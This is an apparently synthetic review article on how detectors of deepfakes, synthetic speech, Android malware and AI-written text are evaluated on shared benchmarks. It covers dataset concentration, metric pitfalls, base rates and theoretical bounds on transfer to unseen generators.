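# Detection research built on one shared dataset: how reported accuracy transfers to unseen generators

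## Detectors, generators and the datasets they are scored on

A detector is a classifier that separates unwanted items from ordinary ones. A deepfake detector identifies images or videos in which software has replaced or altered a face, a malware detector identifies malicious programs, and a detector of AI-written text identifies passages that a language model produced. Researchers build most of these detectors with machine learning. They fit a model to labelled examples of both classes and count how often it classifies new examples correctly. Gathering examples is slow and expensive, and detectors can be compared only if they are tested on the same data, so each field has come to share a few public datasets.

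A shared benchmark of this sort lets researchers measure progress. But its targets come from a few known sources, sometimes only one, while a detector in use has to handle whatever people are making that year. Researchers on deepfakes, speech, text and malware have all had to ask, mostly separately and in different terms, how well a good benchmark score predicts performance in those conditions.

### What a detector computes

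Nearly every detector outputs a single number. In *RAID*, Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) describe the general scheme for text, in which the detector takes in a passage and returns a score, and someone picks the threshold at which the passage is flagged.

*Drebin* (Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues, 2014) describes an Android malware detector simple enough to follow by hand. The detector reads an app's manifest (the file that declares its permissions and components) and its disassembled code, and turns both into a list of strings, such as permissions, system calls and network addresses. Training gives each string a weight, and an app's score is the sum of the weights of its strings. For the FakeInstaller malware family, which sends text messages to premium numbers, the largest contributions come from a system call for sending a text message (1.12) and the permission to send one (0.84).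 The weights reflect only which strings were more common in the malicious apps of the training set than in the ordinary ones.

Deepfake detectors work on the same principle, but their features are harder to interpret. *FaceForensics++* (Rössler, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2019) proposes a pipeline that tracks the face through a video, crops each frame to a region slightly larger than the face, and passes the crop to a neural network that labels the frame real or fake. The network learns its own features, so nobody can read the reasons for a label from a list of weights. Dugan and colleagues divide text detectors into three categories. Neural detectors fine-tune a pre-trained language model on labelled examples, while metric-based detectors compute a statistic from the probabilities that an existing language model assigns to the words. Metric-based detectors can learn much less from any one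 dataset's fakes, although someone still has to choose the reference model and threshold. Commercial detectors give outsiders a verdict and some documentation but no access to the model.

### What counts as a generator

A generator is whatever produces the targets. It can be a single program, but it can also be a method that involves many models. The DeepFakes method in FaceForensics++, for example, requires a newly trained model for every pair of videos. A language model's output also depends on its settings. Always taking the most likely next word gives more repetitive text than sampling at random, and Dugan and colleagues treat the two as separate test conditions. Conventions differ between papers on whether a familiar model with unfamiliar settings counts as an unseen generator.

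Malware fits the scheme only by analogy. The closest equivalent to a generator is a family, a group of malicious programs that share code or behaviour. Arp and colleagues note that members of a family are often the same repackaged app with slight modifications, so they resemble the output of one image model. But people, not a single program, create a family, and they have a reason to rewrite it once scanners detect it, whereas an image model does not change its output when a detector flags it.

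Malware labels are also less reliable than deepfake labels. A researcher who makes a fake video knows that it is fake, but apps are labelled by how many antivirus products flag them. Arp and colleagues called an app malicious if at least two of ten scanners flagged it. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in *TESSERACT*, required at least four reports for malware and none for ordinary software, and discarded the apps in between, about 9% of the repository they drew on. Family names also come from antivirus products, and *An Analysis of Android Malware* found generic and inconsistent labels among the leading engines. An "unseen family" is therefore less clearly defined than an unseen face-swap method. However, malware researchers have an advantage that researchers in the other fields mostly lack, because their samples come from actual circulation and usually carry a date.

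### The main shared datasets

FaceForensics++ is the standard deepfake dataset. Rössler and colleagues took 1,000 videos from YouTube and screened them by hand for nearly frontal, unobstructed faces, because their manipulation methods failed on others. They then applied four methods to every video, producing 4,000 fakes, each available in a lightly and a heavily compressed version. FaceSwap, which uses conventional computer graphics, and DeepFakes, which uses neural networks, put one person's face on another. Face2Face and NeuralTextures keep the identity and change the expression. The fixed split assigns 720 source videos to training, 140 to validation and 140 to testing. With the fakes included, the test set has 140 real and 560 fake videos, as in *Finding Facial Forgery Artifacts with Parts-Based Detectors* (2021). Rössler and colleagues also set up a separate benchmark with a hidden test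 set.

The best-known dataset of generated images comes from *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019). Its training fakes all come from one image generator, ProGAN, to imitate a detector's real situation, in which nobody knows in advance how many generators there will be. The training set holds 720,000 images, half of them real, and the fakes come from 20 versions of ProGAN, each producing a different category of object. The test fakes come from eleven generators, including ProGAN, all of which build images by repeated upsampling and convolution (the operation that gives convolutional neural networks, or CNNs, their name). One of the eleven test sets is a sample of DeepFakes faces from FaceForensics++.

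In speech, the reference point is ASVspoof 2019, the third in a series of challenges about protecting systems that recognise a speaker by voice. The organisers started from recordings of 107 people reading English sentences in a sound-treated room. Four text-to-speech and two voice-conversion systems made the fake utterances for training, and 13 systems, 11 of them new, made those for evaluation (Wang, Yamagishi and colleagues, 2019, *ASVspoof 2019*). The organisers withheld the details until the evaluation was over. The rules forbade any outside speech data, so every detector in the ranking was trained on fake speech from the same six systems (Nautsch, Wang and colleagues, 2021, *ASVspoof 2019*). A parallel part of the challenge covers recordings of genuine speech that an attacker replays.

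The Drebin dataset, named after the detector described above, is a fixed collection of Android apps from August 2010 to October 2012. The Drebin project page counts 179 malware families, but four of them (FakeInstaller, DroidKungFu, Plankton and Opfake) account for 2,830 of the 5,560 malicious apps, just over half. AndroZoo is still growing. Alecci, Ruiz Jiménez and colleagues, in *AndroZoo*, describe it as a continuously expanding repository, and its site lists 27,429,858 apps. Each study draws its own sample, so two studies that report results on AndroZoo may have few apps in common. Kan and colleagues, for example, drew 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018.

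The text dataset HC3 (the Human ChatGPT Comparison Corpus) came out within weeks of ChatGPT's release. In *How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2023) took questions that people had already answered in public datasets and on wiki pages, and put them to ChatGPT through its website, starting a new conversation each time. ChatGPT is the only generator, and 51,336 of the 58,546 English human answers come from a single Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. A smaller Chinese part covers 12,853 questions. Dugan and colleagues built RAID in response to datasets like this. It combines eleven language models with eight domains (news, recipes, poetry and so on), four decoding strategies, and eleven ways of disguising machine text, such as swapping in look-alike characters. The labels for a tenth of it are withheld for testing, and its leaderboard lists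 detectors trained on RAID separately.

The collections differ a good deal in how many of the test generators contributed nothing to the training data:

| Dataset | Ordinary items | Targets | Generators in training | New generators in the test part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ | 1,000 videos | 4,000 videos | 4 | none |
| ProGAN image set (training part) | 360,000 images | 360,000 images | 1 | 10 |
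| ASVspoof 2019, synthetic speech (training part) | 2,580 utterances | 22,800 utterances | 6 | 11 |
| Drebin | 123,453 apps | 5,560 apps | up to 179 families | only by chance, as the split is random |
| AndroZoo sample of Kan and colleagues | 232,843 apps | 26,387 apps | families of 2014 | any that appeared in 2015–2018 |
| HC3, English part | 58,546 answers | 26,903 answers | 1 | none |
| RAID, without disguises | 14,971 documents | 509,014 passages | 11 | none |

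### Scores, thresholds and base rates

At a given threshold, a detector catches some share of its targets and wrongly flags some share of ordinary items, called the false positive rate. Neither figure means much without the other, because lowering the threshold raises both. Arp and colleagues, for instance, report that their detector catches 94% of malware at a false positive rate of 1%.

The threshold is an arbitrary point on each detector's own scale. Dugan and colleagues ran twelve text detectors at the seemingly natural threshold of 0.5 and got false positive rates from zero for Binoculars to 99.3% for GLTR, both metric-based detectors. They therefore set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 5% of the human-written texts, then compared how much machine-generated text each one caught.

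The most common summary avoids thresholds. AUC, the area under the curve that plots fakes caught against false alarms as the threshold moves, equals the chance that a random fake gets a higher score than a random real item. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Because AUC depends only on ranking, it can hide a failure that matters in use. Suppose a new batch of videos is compressed differently, and this raises every score by the same amount, real and fake alike. The AUC stays the same, but a threshold fixed beforehand now flags many more real videos. Wang and Zhang's image study uses a related ranking score, average precision, which depends on the proportion of fakes, although they describe it as insensitive to that proportion. A detector that guesses gets an average precision equal to the proportion of fakes, which is 50% in their tests.

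Speech researchers traditionally report the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where missed targets and false alarms are equally frequent. In the 2019 challenge it became a secondary metric. The main one, the tandem detection cost function, weights a detector's errors by their effect on the speaker-recognition system behind it. It is 0 for a detector that makes no errors and 1 for one that is no better than accepting or rejecting everything. For both metrics, the threshold is chosen using the test labels. Nautsch and colleagues call this oracle calibration, and it isn't possible when running a detector on new material, where the labels are unknown.

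None of these figures gives the chance that a particular alarm is right. That depends on the base rate, the share of targets among all the items a detector meets. Take 100,000 files of which 1% are fake, and a detector that catches 95% of fakes and flags 5% of real files (an equal error rate of 5%). It catches 950 of the 1,000 fakes. It also flags 4,950 of the 99,000 real files. Of its 5,900 alarms, about 16% are right. In general, with base rate *b*, detection rate *d* and false positive rate *f*, the share of correct alarms is

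*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

On the FaceForensics++ test set, where four in five videos are fake, the same detector would raise 532 true alarms and 7 false ones, so almost 99% of its alarms would be right. With 10% malware, that share would be 68%. Kan and colleagues settled on 10% after finding estimates for Android between 6% and 16.3%.

The formula also shows that when targets are rare, improvement has to come from reducing false alarms. In the 1% example, catching every fake would raise the share of alarms that are correct only to about 17%. To make nine alarms in ten correct, the detector would have to flag no more than about one real file in 940. Axelsson made this argument in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* for software that watches computer systems for break-ins, and concluded that the false alarm rate limits such software. An earlier version, Axelsson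 (1999), said the software would need a false alarm rate of around one in 100,000.

### A ladder of tests

Tests of a detector differ in how much the test material differs from the training material. The least demanding is the in-benchmark test, where both come from one collection and the same generators. Arp and colleagues split their apps at random, two thirds for training and one third for testing, and averaged over ten such splits, so variants of one family regularly landed on both sides. Deepfake researchers at least keep all frames of a video on one side. Even so, in-benchmark scores on one dataset may not be comparable, because papers can split it differently. *Architecture-Adaptive Uncertainty Fusion for Deepfake Detection* (2026) trains and tests in-domain on FaceForensics++ but divides the videos 60/20/20 instead of using the original 720/140/140 split.

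A cross-generator test holds out some generators for the test and keeps the rest of the collection as constant as possible. ASVspoof 2019 nearly provides such a test, since its new speech systems imitate speakers from the same corpus, recorded in the same way. The ProGAN image set is less controlled because its real images come from each generator's own training data, so they change with the generator.

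A cross-dataset test changes the fakes, the real videos and the processing at once. This is closer to practice but harder to interpret, because any of the three could be the cause of a lower score. The 2026 deepfake paper reports tests on two other datasets after training on FaceForensics++. Celeb-DF has 590 real celebrity videos and 5,639 fake ones from an improved synthesis pipeline, and the Deepfake Detection Challenge collection has other manipulation methods, lighting and compression.

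Time-ordered tests put every training item before every test item. Kan and colleagues train on apps from 2014 and test on apps from the following four years. With a random split, a detector could learn to recognise a 2016 app from its 2018 variant, which did not exist in 2016. The design needs trustworthy dates, which is one reason it suits malware research best.

Field-collected sets consist of material from real circulation. Apps crawled from markets generally qualify. For video, speech and text, researchers have to find fakes that strangers made, usually without knowing which generator was used and sometimes without being certain that the items are fake. These tests come closest to deployment, but whoever builds the set still determines the base rate by deciding how many ordinary items to include. Tests closer to deployment are not necessarily harder, since an old or crude fake from the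 field may be easier to detect than a careful one from the laboratory.

### Three causes of a transfer gap

The transfer gap is a detector's score on the benchmark minus its score on unseen generators or on another dataset. At least three things can cause a gap.

When many teams tune their detectors against the same 700 test videos and publish the versions that score best, some of the winner's margin is luck. If 100 detectors each had a true accuracy of 95% and made their errors independently, the best would score roughly 97% on 700 videos. Real detectors share many of their errors, which shrinks the effect, while repeated tuning by each team enlarges it. Hidden test sets limit the tuning. Measuring the luck requires new videos collected in the same way from the same generators, so that a change of generator can't explain any drop in accuracy.

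Shortcuts are features that separate the classes in one dataset but have no stable link to being a target. Answer length may be one in HC3. In its English open-domain questions, human answers average 35 words and ChatGPT's average 132, so a program that only counted words could probably sort many of them, but it would stop working if ChatGPT were asked to be brief. A subtler shortcut can arise in FaceForensics++. Trinh and Liu (2021) found in *An Examination of Fairness of AI Models for Deepfake Detection* that the people in that dataset are overwhelmingly white, and that swapping faces between people of different race or gender tends to produce irregular-looking results. A detector can then learn to associate irregular faces with fakery, although a better swap, or one between similar people, would not look irregular. To expose a shortcut, researchers need to change the ordinary items or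 the processing while keeping the generators the same.

The remaining cause is that new generators leave different traces. The detector may have learned a real feature of its training fakes, such as the pattern left by a certain upsampling method, that the next generator does not produce. Wang and Zhang's team warned in 2019 that a detector built for one technique would probably lose its value soon, as the technique became obsolete. Adding more items from the old generators or cleaning the dataset does not fix this. A test can isolate this cause by adding a new generator while keeping the real items, subject matter and compression unchanged.

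## How much of the research rests on one dataset

A flawed dataset does more harm when more researchers rely on it. When most of a field trains on the same videos or apps, a shortcut in that data gets into most of the field's detectors rather than just one team's, and a lucky score on the shared test set can decide which methods other researchers copy.

In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) measured how far machine learning research concentrates on particular datasets. They used Papers With Code, a public catalogue that links papers to the datasets they use, to calculate a Gini coefficient for each of 133 tasks. The coefficient is 0 if papers use all of a task's datasets equally often and 1 if they all use the same one. For example, if papers use a task's four datasets 65, 15, 15 and 5 times, the coefficient is 0.60, after the study's correction for small numbers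 of datasets. The median across tasks in 2020 was also 0.60. After allowing for each task's size and age, they estimated that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020, though more slowly, if at all, in language tasks. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of the 43,140 dataset uses that they could trace to an institution.

The catalogue is noisy because many of the uses it lists were found by searching papers for a dataset's name. Koch and colleagues therefore dropped any use where the paper and the dataset had no task in common. Their figures also describe machine learning in general, while the evidence on detectors comes from literature reviews and specialists' remarks.

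### Counts for detection research

Malware research has the best counts of how often papers use the same dataset. *Feature-Centric Approaches to Android Malware Analysis* (Maganur, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reviews 68 papers published between 2009 and 2025. The Drebin dataset appears in 39 of them (57%), although its newest apps date from October 2012. VirusShare, a repository of malware samples, appears in 20, AndroZoo in 14, and MalGenome, an older collection of 1,260 malicious apps, in 12. The review kept only papers of at least ten pages, which cut 1,664 search results to 96 before anyone judged their relevance, so its counts may not apply to short papers.

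Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) found a lower share in *Beyond the TESSERACT*. They started with papers that cite Drebin or MalGenome and followed citations to newer datasets, mainly within four leading security conferences. Among 527 papers, they found 42 Android datasets and 154 papers that explicitly used one. Drebin had the highest count, 46, or about 30% of the 154. Drebin ranks first in both reviews, but its share differs by nearly a factor of two depending on which papers the reviewers included.

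Citation counts are a much worse guide to dataset use than either review. Drebin and MalGenome have more than 3,000 citations each, and 4,995 papers cite at least one of them. Many of those papers cite Drebin for its method or as history, without using its apps. Even among the 527 papers that Chow and colleagues selected, fewer than a third explicitly used any Android dataset.

Counting uses by name can also understate how much the research depends on Drebin. About ten of the other datasets in Chow and colleagues' list took some of their apps from Drebin, and Drebin itself took some from MalGenome. If a paper trains on one of these datasets and tests on another, the same apps may be in both, even though it looks like a cross-dataset test.

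*Towards a Fair Comparison and Realistic Evaluation Framework of Android Malware Detectors* (2022) warns that most of five popular Android datasets were over five years old and might hold outdated malware. Researchers have nevertheless kept using old datasets. *Security through the Eyes of AI* (2025), a survey of detectors that convert a program's bytes into an image and classify it, describes Drebin as the most widely used Android dataset, even in recent work. The survey considers the standard collections better suited to recognising known malicious files than to detecting malware in general.

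For deepfakes, the available sources rank datasets by how widely they are used but don't count the papers that use them. *Deepfake Detection* (2022), a survey of detector reliability, calls FaceForensics++ the most widely adopted dataset in the field. *Fighting Malicious Media Data* (2022) groups it with Celeb-DF and a Google collection called DFD as the most widely adopted by far, and *ForensicHub* (2025) still calls it the most widely used benchmark. "Most widely used" could mean nine papers in ten or three in ten. *Deepfake Detection* attributes the choice of FaceForensics++ to its good organisation and its coverage of several kinds of manipulation, and reports that most researchers use the lightly compressed version because its quality is close to that of deepfakes in circulation.

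In speech, a challenge supplies both the data and the researchers who use it. According to *Introduction to Voice Presentation Attack Detection and Recent Advances* (2019), 113 teams requested the data for ASVspoof 2017, the edition about replayed recordings, and 49 submitted a system by the deadline. In *Dataset artefacts in anti-spoofing systems*, Chettri, Benetos and Sturm (2020) counted more than 60 papers that used the dataset. They wrote that none of these papers had tried to find out why detectors succeeded on it. One team had reported an equal error rate of 0% on the dataset's first version, in which stretches of digital silence were known to give away genuine recordings.

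### Training on FaceForensics++ and ranking on Celeb-DF

Deepfake research routinely relies on one dataset. In *DeepfakeBench*, which presents a toolkit that trains and tests 15 published detectors under the same conditions, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe the usual practice as training on FaceForensics++ and testing on other datasets. *A Dual-Branch Fusion Model for Deepfake Detection* is typical. It follows the official FaceForensics++ split, evaluates generalisation on Celeb-DF, and then adds a newer dataset.

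This procedure improves on testing within FaceForensics++, because recognising quirks of the FaceForensics++ videos doesn't raise a detector's score on Celeb-DF. But "generalises" then means only "works on Celeb-DF", and the fakes in the two collections are more alike than one would expect from their different names.

Face-swapping software usually trains two neural networks that share an encoder, which compresses a face into a short description, but have separate decoders, one for each person. To make a swap, the software encodes one person's face, runs it through the other person's decoder, and blends the result into the original frame. Yan and colleagues list Celeb-DF, DFD, the Deepfake Detection Challenge data and the DeepFakes part of FaceForensics++ among the collections made this way. In all of these swaps, a network generates part of the picture and a camera records the rest, so sharpness,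 noise or colour may not match at the seam.

Some detectors look for signs that a synthetic face was pasted into a frame. DSP-FWA looks for the distortion left when software resizes the face to fit, and Face X-ray looks for the blending boundary. Both train partly or entirely on fakes made by blending real photographs, so they can learn these signs without a face-swap program. Such a detector can do well on Celeb-DF without training on its generator's output, because the faces in Celeb-DF were also pasted in. But a high score there doesn't show whether it can detect an image that a generator produced whole, which has no seam.

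Detectors that look for signs of blending don't always have an advantage, even on blended fakes. When Yan and colleagues trained every detector on FaceForensics++ and tested it on eight other collections, Face X-ray had an average AUC of 0.699, while Xception, a standard image classifier not designed to look for blending, averaged 0.772. On DeeperForensics, another face-swap collection, DSP-FWA scored highest of the 15 detectors (0.933) and Face X-ray lowest (0.553). Yan and colleagues had to rebuild Face X-ray from its published description and write the training code for DSP-FWA themselves, so the original versions may well do better. Still, these results cast doubt on whether the blending approach can detect even face swaps in general.

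Methods have converged in the other fields too. *An explainability study of the constant Q cepstral coefficient spoofing countermeasure* (2020) reports that 26 of the 48 participants in ASVspoof 2019 used constant Q cepstral coefficients as part of their systems. These coefficients summarise the spectrum of a recording, with finer frequency detail at low pitches. Researchers first used them to detect synthetic and converted speech, and later to detect replayed speech. In Android malware detection, Chow and colleagues chose five detectors to represent the state of the art. Four of them represent an app using Drebin's list of features or a subset of it, even when they train on apps newer than Drebin's, so all four miss any trace that these features do not record.

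### Choosing the model on the test set

The detector a paper reports is normally one of many snapshots that researchers saved during training. The accepted method is to pick the snapshot that does best on a separate validation set and run only that one on the test set.

Yan and colleagues state in their appendix that they did not use a validation set. They kept the model snapshot that scored best on the test data, citing earlier papers that had done the same. For their main results, they chose a snapshot separately for each test dataset, so the "Xception" scores of 0.737 on Celeb-DF and 0.938 on UADFV, a small early dataset, may come from different snapshots. They report the average of the three best scores instead of the single best to make the figures more stable.

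This inflates the scores in two ways, of which luck is the more familiar. Training on FaceForensics++ raises the score on that dataset but does not directly optimize the score on Celeb-DF, which fluctuates from one snapshot to the next. Suppose the Celeb-DF score has a mean of 0.74 and a standard deviation of 0.02, and the researcher saves 20 snapshots. If the fluctuations were independent, the best snapshot would score about 0.78 on average, and the top three would average about 0.77. Neighbouring snapshots resemble each other, so the real effect is probably smaller. But in Yan and colleagues' results, the average AUC on other datasets is 0.772 for Xception and 0.788 for SPSL, the best of the 15 detectors, and selection alone could produce that difference of 0.016.

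The other problem would remain even if Celeb-DF were large enough to rule out luck. Some snapshots really are better than others at detecting its fakes, but finding the better ones requires labelled examples of those fakes, and a person using the detector on an unseen generator has none from that generator. A score chosen this way therefore measures how well the detector could do if somebody had already identified the right snapshot for the new generator, which is an easier situation than the one the test is supposed to imitate.

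When everyone reports the peak test score, some of the inflation cancels out, so rankings are distorted less than absolute scores. Rankings still favor unstable detectors, because a detector whose score swings widely has a higher peak than a steady one with the same average. Yan and colleagues noticed that some detectors were volatile, and they also published performance curves for each detector's final snapshot, which was not chosen using test data.

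The toolkit's dataset layout makes it easy to choose a snapshot on test data, because Celeb-DF and the Deepfake Detection Challenge data each use the same videos for validation and testing. The appendix also describes Celeb-DF's test videos as a subset of its training videos. This overlap doesn't affect a detector trained on FaceForensics++, but one trained on Celeb-DF with these settings would be tested on videos from its training set. A cleaner procedure would be to choose the snapshot on the validation videos of FaceForensics++, or on a third collection set aside for the purpose, and then test it once on Celeb-DF.

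Even then, Celeb-DF would not be entirely unseen, though each paper may treat it as new. The field has been adapting to it for years, because researchers who design a new detector know what worked on it before and are more likely to publish ideas that raise the detector's score on it.

### The case for a shared benchmark

Comparisons between detectors are much less reliable without a shared benchmark. Yan and colleagues built their toolkit because deepfake papers differed in how they cropped faces, how many frames they took from each video, and whether they scored frames or whole videos. They found that such choices could matter as much as the detection method. Replacing the first layer of ResNet, a standard network, with a different type raised its AUC on Celeb-DF from 0.703 to 0.758. Seven of the eight detectors built on Xception had AUCs between 0.735 and 0.765 on the same data. A team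 that tested a new method on a good network and an old method on a poor one could easily credit the new method with a gain that came from the network. Plain classifiers such as Xception performed nearly as well as far more elaborate detectors, but this became clear only when they were all tested under the same conditions.

Chow and colleagues give a similar warning about malware detection. They ran the same five detectors on two carefully built collections covering the same years, 2014 to 2018, and all five scored consistently higher on one of them. The builders had labelled apps by different rules and drawn on different sources. If one paper reports a detector's score on the first collection and another paper reports a different detector's score on the second, the two scores don't show which detector is better.

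Text detection has few shared tests, which makes reported accuracy hard to judge. In RAID, Dugan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that many detectors claimed an accuracy of 99% or more, yet very few had been tested on shared benchmarks. Developers who choose their own tests can choose easy ones, even unintentionally, and outsiders can't check the results if the data are private.

Koch and colleagues worry about concentration but also describe its advantages. A wealthy institution can pay to collect and label data that a small laboratory could never afford, and everyone can then take part. An agreed measure also lets researchers see whether a new method is an advance without waiting for slower judgements such as peer review. They add that a field needs to concentrate on a benchmark for a while to learn whether it is any good. ASVspoof 2017 supports this. Because the dataset was public, Chettri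 and colleagues could find its faults and publish new annotations marking where speech starts and ends in its recordings, which outside researchers could not have done with a company's private test set.

### One test, or one source of training data

Much of the disagreement about shared benchmarks is easier to settle if the test and the training data are considered separately, because a field can share one without the other. RAID is mainly a shared test, whereas ASVspoof 2019 fixed both the test and the training data by barring outside speech data. Deepfake researchers also share both, but by custom, since no rule requires them to train on FaceForensics++.

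Overusing a shared test makes its scores less reliable. Scores creep up because researchers select the methods that do well on that test, and they neglect any kind of fake it leaves out. The detectors themselves may be no worse. Organisers can make the scores reliable again by keeping labels secret, or by collecting new test items and running the existing detectors on them.

Training too many detectors on the same dataset makes them worse, because they learn from the same fakes and tend to miss the same things. Suppose a video platform runs three detectors, each of which misses 10% of fakes. If their errors are independent, only one fake in a thousand gets past all three. But if all three rely on the same trace from FaceForensics++, fakes from a generator that doesn't leave this trace can get past all of them, and the three together protect the platform no better than one would. A better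 test would reveal the problem, but fixing it would require different training data or a different method.

Fixing the training data is still useful for comparing methods. If two teams train on the same fakes and one gets better results on new generators, the difference comes from the method or from luck, not from a larger collection. It is a mistake to treat the better score as a forecast of a product's accuracy, because someone building a detector for use has no reason to train on only four manipulation methods from 2019.

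Most published counts of dataset use don't separate training from testing. In their review, Maganur and colleagues count a paper that trained on Drebin the same as one that used it only as an additional test, and the five most used datasets together account for 92 uses in 68 papers, so some papers used more than one. The evidence is more specific for FaceForensics++, which both the 2022 reliability survey and Yan and colleagues describe as the usual training set. All of these counts cover published research. Companies that sell detectors rarely disclose their training data, so it is unclear from these counts how much commercial detectors depend on the same datasets.

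## What theory says about unseen generators

A detector trained on the four manipulation methods of FaceForensics++ will be used on fakes made in other ways. Learning theory has a general result about classifiers applied to data that differs from their training data. Researchers on AI-written text have also argued about whether any detector can succeed, however well trained.

### The domain-adaptation bound

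In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009) consider a classifier that learns from one distribution of data and then has to work on another. For a detector, the first distribution is the benchmark, and the second is the mix of real and fake items it meets once a new generator is in use. Their theorem applies to a whole class of detectors, such as every possible setting of one neural network's weights. For each detector *h* in the class,

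error of *h* on new data ≤ error of *h* on the benchmark + ½*d* + *λ*.

The divergence *d* measures how differently the class behaves on the two kinds of data. Any two detectors in the class disagree on some share of benchmark items and some share of new items, and *d* is twice the largest difference between those two shares over all pairs of detectors. The joint error *λ* is the lowest sum of benchmark error and new-data error that any single detector in the class can reach. If *λ* is large, no detector in the class is accurate on both, so training on the benchmark cannot be expected to produce one.

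The proof compares *h* with the best joint detector, *h*\*. On new data, the error rate of *h* is at most the error rate of *h*\* plus the rate at which the two disagree. That disagreement rate is at most ½*d* higher than their disagreement rate on the benchmark. On the benchmark, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their error rates. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

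A benchmark's own test set estimates only the error of *h* on the benchmark, because its fakes come from the same generators as the training fakes. Estimating *d* requires items from the new generator, but they don't have to be labelled. A researcher can train a classifier to tell benchmark items from new ones, and the more accurate the classifier, the larger the estimate of *d*. This gives only a lower estimate, but the bound requires an upper one. Estimating *λ* requires labelled items from the new generator, and as Ben-David and colleagues point out, someone with enough of those would not need to transfer a detector.

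### A toy detector

Suppose an artefact appears in 99% of a benchmark's fakes and 1% of its real items, and a detector flags every item that has it. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of fakes caught and the share of real items passed, is 99%. If a new generator leaves the artefact in only 10% of its fakes, balanced accuracy falls to (10% + 99%)/2 = 54.5%, barely better than guessing. The false positive rate stays at 1%, so monitoring false alarms would not reveal the drop.

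Now suppose there is also a weaker trace, which appears in 90% of the fakes from both generators and in 10% of real items. Let the class contain detectors that use either feature, and assume that the two features occur independently within the real items and within each generator's fakes. With equal numbers of real and fake items, ½*d* is 0.445 and *λ* is 0.20, which gives these errors:

| Feature the detector uses | Error on the benchmark | Bound for the new generator | Actual error on the new generator |
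|---|---|---|---|
| Strong artefact | 0.01 | 0.655 | 0.455 |
| Weaker trace | 0.10 | 0.745 | 0.10 |

Both bounds are worse than the 0.50 that guessing achieves, so neither is useful as a forecast. This is also common in practice. When Ben-David and colleagues transferred a classifier of product reviews from books or DVDs to clothing, their estimate of the distance alone was well above 0.50.

The bound also ranks the two detectors in the wrong order. Since *d* and *λ* are properties of the class, they add the same amount to every detector's benchmark error and leave the benchmark's ranking unchanged. Training also favours the artefact, because it gives 99% accuracy rather than 90%. *Suppressing Forgery-Specific Shortcuts for Generalizable Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes the same problem in real detectors, which learn signals that predict the training forgeries very well but transfer poorly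 to other methods. Gaps as large as the one in the toy example also occur in practice. *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?* (2025) reports accuracies that often fall below 55% on unseen image generators, although the best method reached 93.9%.

A divergence of zero does not guarantee low error on new data either, as *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes. If phone cameras started to leave the artefact in ordinary photos while new fakes stopped leaving it, the share of items with the artefact could stay exactly the same. A detector relying on it would then show no divergence yet get nearly everything wrong, and the increase in error would appear entirely in *λ*.

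Training on several generators can tighten the bound. Ben-David and colleagues extend their result to mixtures of sources, where the divergence is small if some weighted mixture of the known sources resembles the new data. *A General Method for Detecting Information Generated by Large Language Models* (2025) applies a similar argument to text, bounding the error on an unseen language model using the errors on known combinations of model and subject area and the distance between those combinations. These results favor a varied training set, but variety helps less when no mixture of the known generators resembles the new one.

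### How well the best possible text detector can do

The toy detector failed because it had learned from the wrong machine text. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) studies the limits of a detector without that problem. Its result depends on the total variation distance, TV, between human and machine text. TV is the largest difference, over all sets of texts, between the probability that a machine's text falls in the set and the probability that a person's does. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

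The texts that a detector flags form such a set, so its detection rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. Taking the best curve that this rule allows and computing the area under it gives

AUC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2.

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is 0.2, a detector's AUC can be at most 0.68. At a TV of 0.5, it can be at most 0.875. The limit is more restrictive where false accusations do serious harm and the false positive rate must be low. At a TV of 0.5 and a false positive rate of 1%, a detector can catch at most 51% of machine text. Catching 90% at that rate requires a TV of at least 0.89.

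The inequality is proved for any two distributions, and *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025) applies it to generated images. The forecast that detection will keep getting harder also assumes that better language models write text closer to human text. Sadasivan and colleagues tested this assumption on small networks that learned an artificial language, where they could calculate the total variation distance (TV) exactly. They also tested it on four sizes of GPT-2, sorting the vocabulary into five groups to make TV feasible to estimate. TV fell as the models grew in both tests. These results are weak evidence about current chatbots, because developers also train chatbots towards a preferred style that need not be closer to human writing.

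If a classifier has balanced accuracy *a*, the total variation distance (TV) between the collections of human and machine text is at least 2*a* − 1, so 99% accuracy means a TV of at least 0.98. But that distance includes every difference between the collections, such as answer length in HC3, and it applies only to the generator that produced the machine text.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that the limit is too pessimistic when a detector has more than one sample. If the samples are independent and come from one source, the TV between collections of them approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of samples grows. The number needed for a given AUC grows roughly as 1/TV², so halving the TV requires about four times as many samples. For example, suppose a phrase appears in 55% of machine texts and 45% of human ones,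 a TV of 0.1. Checking a single text for the phrase gives an AUC of 0.55, while counting how many of 100 texts from the same account contain it gives about 0.92.

In their experiments, giving a simple classifier two texts instead of one raised its AUC from 0.73 to 0.97. Theory predicts an improvement, but this one is surprisingly large. If the scores followed a bell curve, a second independent text would raise the AUC only to about 0.81, so some of the gain probably came from retraining the classifier on pairs. Paraphrasing the machine text reduced a detector's performance by about 15%, though longer passages still helped.

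Later papers mostly dispute how often real cases meet these conditions. Chakraborty and colleagues themselves show that detection requires more samples when sentences depend on one another. *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) considers machine text that is partly human-like. Under its bounds, a detector needs four times as much text when half of the text is human-like.

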